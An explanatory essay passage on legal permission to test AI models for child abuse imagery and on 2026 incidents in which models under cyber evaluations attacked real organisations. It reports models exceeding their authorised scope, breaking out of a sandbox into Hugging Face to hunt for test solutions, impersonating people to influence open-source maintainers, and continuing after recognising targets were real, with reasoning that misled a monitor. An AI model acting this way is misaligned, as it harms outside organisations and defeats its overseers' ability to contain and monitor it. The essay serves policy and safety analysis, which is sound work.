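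Authorization in Britain also wouldn't bind American prosecutors. If a British charity tested a model on servers in the United States, the model would generate the images there, and the American company running the servers would have to consider its own liability. The defense may therefore work best for models that testers can run in Britain, unless Congress passes a similar one.

Testing is also voluntary, so a developer that prefers not to know can choose not to apply. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the new power but points out that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them", and wants mandatory assessment before release. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that other campaigners thought the plan did not go far enough. Their criticism is fair, but permission has to come first, because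 a government can't sensibly order companies to do something its criminal law forbids.

### The case for a narrow permission

The ban on testing mostly stops people who would report what they found. Offenders already break the law, and they can modify downloaded models on their own computers. As the Home Office memorandum notes, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check that a repair works. A company that learns that its model produced an abusive image can change a filter the same day, but it can't lawfully repeat the test to see whether the change worked.

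Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse imagery can cause a harm that most adversarial tests don't, because an image generated in a test may resemble a real child. A government spokesperson quoted by Free Press Journal said that such imagery often contains the likeness of real children. Testers should therefore generate as few images as they need to answer their question. They should also try lawful substitutes first, because a model that fails those tests needs to be fixed before anyone tests it further.

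The most obvious worry is that people will abuse the permission, which is a good reason to prefer the British design to a general good-faith exception. Under a general exception, anyone caught with this material could claim to be a researcher, and a court would have to decide whether that was true. Under the British system, police can check whether a minister authorized the person beforehand. The British system shuts out most independent testers, which would be a serious loss in research on bias or medical advice, but here that loss is smaller than the danger of giving offenders a ready excuse. An authorized organization might still employ someone who wants access for the wrong reasons, so the conditions of authorization should include staff checks and a record of every test.

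Software can classify most images and delete them without anyone seeing them, but a person still has to examine at least a sample to find out how many mistakes it makes. This work can distress even experienced analysts. The government said in its November 2025 announcement that it would bring together experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. A large developer or the IWF can provide counseling and secure rooms more easily than a small charity can, which is another reason to expect few authorized testers.

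Strict handling rules make the findings hard to check. A tester can't publish the images or send them to a colleague, and if she deletes them quickly, even another authorized body can't review her judgments. The public would have to rely on a summary, perhaps from the developer whose product was tested. Ministers could reduce this problem by having a second authorized body repeat some tests independently and by requiring developers to disclose how often their safeguards failed.

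The protection should also end when the test does. A developer that finds a failure and releases the model anyway should not be able to use its testing authorization as a defense for what customers then produce. The British text fits this limit reasonably well because it protects only activities carried out in the course of testing or in connection with it. An American safe harbor would need a similar limit, or it might also protect companies that ignore the failures they find.

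## AI models that went beyond the scope of their tests in 2026

In 2026, several AI models exceeded the limits of their permission during hacking tests that their developers had ordered. They entered the computers of organizations that had never agreed to a test. In the earlier cases, a person had decided whether to exceed the limits.

Developers run these tests, which they call cyber evaluations, to learn how much damage an attacker could do with a model. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers often switch off the filters that block hacking requests in the public version, to measure what the underlying model can do. People outside the test then depend mostly on the test environment to contain the model.

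### Real targets in Irregular's simulated tests

Several developers buy cyber evaluations from Irregular. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) describes it as a Tel Aviv security-testing company formerly called Pattern Labs. Some of Irregular's test environments had a working internet connection that the developers didn't know about.

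On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing its old transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents.

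One scenario featured an invented company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

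In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In another exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

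Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In its July report, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" treated the real internet as part of the simulation. But in September, after replaying the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret signs of the real internet in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's good behavior may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

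Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, found in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

OpenAI had a case much like Opus 4.7's. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that an invented target name had matched a real domain, and that its model had exploited the website and operated it with credentials it had found. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google was the last of the four developers to disclose its case.

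Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario in which an invented name matched a real domain. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the check missed this little-known domain. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Because it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, even a fault this rare will probably appear eventually.

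Irregular also said that all the developers' disclosures stemmed from one issue in a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Irregular did not give the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many organizations its tests affected.

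### What the permission covered

The organizations whose systems the models entered had not consented. The developers had consented to the tests, and Irregular had agreed to run them, but neither could authorize access to systems that other organizations controlled. Unlike the Iowa courts, which occupied part of the building they wanted tested, Anthropic and Irregular had no claim to the websites.

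It is less clear what the models' instructions allowed. Everyone involved meant the exercise to stay inside the simulation, but Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. They stated only that the model had no internet access. This was false, and it described the environment without telling the model what to do if it found a connection.

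Irregular says its instructions for the scenario with the matching name included the internal addresses where the model should find the target. Both accounts could be true, because a list of places to look doesn't forbid looking elsewhere. Facebook's bounty left a similar gap when Wesley Wineberg found the storage keys. Given such a gap, a human contractor would normally assume a stranger's website is off limits, or ask the client.

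The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a clearer scope for a test that began on July 25. Its prompt identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, but it didn't tell them which uses were allowed. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the most serious episode, according to EDRM, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the people who maintain real open-source software. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

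A more explicit prompt might not have stopped Mythos 5. In a review published on October 23, AISI found that the model continued even after being told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, also reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with its attack on the real company much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. Explicit limits are therefore worth writing, but a tester can't rely on a model to follow them the way a client relies on a firm that has signed a contract.

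Nobody could settle a dispute over scope while the tests were running. In Iowa, a sergeant could telephone the client, but the organizations under attack in these tests didn't know that there was a test or whom to call about it. Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the company generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

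The models in Irregular's tests got out through a connection that someone had left open, but OpenAI's models had to break out. In early July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with one link to outside software. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that on July 9 the models found a flaw in this software that let them reach the internet, and that they entered Hugging Face's systems two days later.

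Hugging Face's investigators believe the agent inferred that the site might host solutions to its test and looked for those instead of solving the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

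How the models got out affects how much blame their developers deserve. Anyone who had checked Irregular's connection could have closed it, whereas OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw. But OpenAI had chosen to test the models' skill at finding and exploiting flaws, with reduced safeguards, so it had reason to expect them to look for flaws in the sandbox too.

This distinction makes little difference to the organizations whose systems the models entered. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI permission, nor had the owner of the little-known domain given Irregular permission. If a sandbox fails to contain a model, that failure doesn't give the model a right to enter outside systems.

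### Who could be liable

The CFAA punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and no person appears to have intended these intrusions. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies were trying to hack anyone. He also doubted that a court would attribute an agent's intentions to its developer (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

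The law is hard to apply to what Opus 4.7's transcripts show. If a human tester had written that a target belonged to a real company and then carried on, a prosecutor could use the note as evidence of intent. Opus 4.7 produced similar text, but nobody at Anthropic had read it at the time.

Mondaq suggests that a company could be exposed under the CFAA's clause on reckless damage if it disables a model's safeguards but leaves the model connected to outside networks. However, the clause still requires the access to be intentional, even though the damage need only be reckless. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, also thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Such a case would be stronger after the summer of 2026, because a developer that repeated the mistake could hardly claim surprise.

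A civil claim for negligence doesn't require intent. The owner of a breached system would have to show that a developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express notes that breaches become easier to call foreseeable as they become more common, and that the companies involved could also sue one another. Anthropic might argue that Irregular misconfigured the test, and Irregular might argue that Anthropic should have checked it. Anthropic's report describes a "misunderstanding" between the two, which suggests that the evidence would not all favor one company.

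No court has decided how to establish intent when a program enters a computer on its own. An appeals court ruled on August 5 that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over Perplexity's AI agents, but those agents were acting for human users. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

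Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no one had brought criminal charges as of October 13. The FBI had not announced an investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude all the tests described here. Mills also reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

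Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the suit relies on California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to bring a suit.

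LASST claims that the incident harmed it by forcing it to spend resources on educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This injury is much less direct than Hugging Face's, because the agents did not enter LASST's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Florida's attorney general has separately asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

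California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair competition. The claims focus on how OpenAI ran its tests, so the state may not have to prove that anyone meant an agent to enter Hugging Face. Bonta wants changes to those practices and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In the complaint, he says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, though NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem other leading developers share. No court has tested the allegations.

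All three suits are against OpenAI, and none names Irregular as a defendant. Anthropic has faced questions from Congress instead. In September, Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. Anthropic had not answered this in its reply to his first letter.

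### New conditions for testers

Anthropic's halt was short. By August 31 it had resumed external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, but it now asks every organization that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

- The test runs without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
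- Before the real test, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because models often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
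- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, ends it if the model goes outside and alerts a person.

Human testers sign similar rules of engagement, but on the assumption that the test environment is what both sides think it is. According to a commentary in SC Media, contracts for AI evaluations should also cover the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

SC Media's columnist proposes three terms. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its network settings and the safeguards in place. It would notify every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. Customers could also ask it to check their past runs against the faulty configuration. The last term would help a small customer that can't search 141,006 transcripts itself. Even Anthropic missed an incident in its first search,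 so a right to a second search is worth having.

These terms protect the customer, but the contract should also specify who must notify the outsiders whose systems a model entered, and how quickly. Anthropic published the date it notified the organizations in its first three incidents, but Irregular wrote only that it had "ensured that the affected parties were notified", without saying when or by whom. The clauses on who pays for damage, which Scarfone and colleagues recommended for human testers in 2008, would be just as useful here.

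Keeping records is also a problem, because the transcripts may contain the victims' passwords and customer data. Bug bounty rules normally require testers to delete such material, but an evaluator that deletes it may destroy evidence that the victim, investigators or later reviewers need. Keeping it in sealed storage that few people can access is a reasonable compromise, and the evaluator should tell the victim what it has kept.

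METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, also checked its own past tests and said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Tighter limits and what they might hide

Anthropic and OpenAI understood that Irregular's environments were not supposed to have internet access. Checking the connection before each run would therefore have protected outsiders without removing anything the developers meant to measure. The check would have taken some time, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation, but a developer can allow another day.

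The argument against tighter limits is stronger for tests that deliberately use the internet. Irregular argues that controlled access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations" because real attackers use the internet. A model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed with tools it could download in seconds, so a developer relying on the sealed test might release it with safeguards that are too weak. AISI enabled internet access for its July test for much the same reason.

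Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not revealed that a model could misbehave as severely as in these accidents. It had never given a model a hacking exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was simulated or real and no solution within the permitted scope. Irregular created that situation by mistake, and people outside the test were harmed.

Anthropic has since shown that it can study much of this behavior in a simulated version of the exercise. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models were willing only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet. A sealed test can therefore reveal a dangerous tendency, but it is less reliable for estimating how often that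 tendency would cause harm outside the test.

For the remaining questions, testers could allow limited internet access if they can stop a model before it touches anyone else's system. Anthropic now requires this safeguard for such tests of its unreleased models. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from the earlier incidents. A separate monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. A monitor should therefore check the model's actions against a list of permitted systems, regardless of how the model describes its targets.

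Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that in October, after finding that its models had also tried to get into US government websites during evaluations, Anthropic said it no longer runs some public evaluations and has moved others offline or rebuilt them to avoid live websites. One of the tasks behind these incidents was to identify the place in a photograph, which doesn't involve hacking. Developers can run many such tasks on offline copies, but those copies can't show how a model behaves when a live website requires a fee or a password. To measure that safely, a developer would need websites whose owners have agreed to take part.
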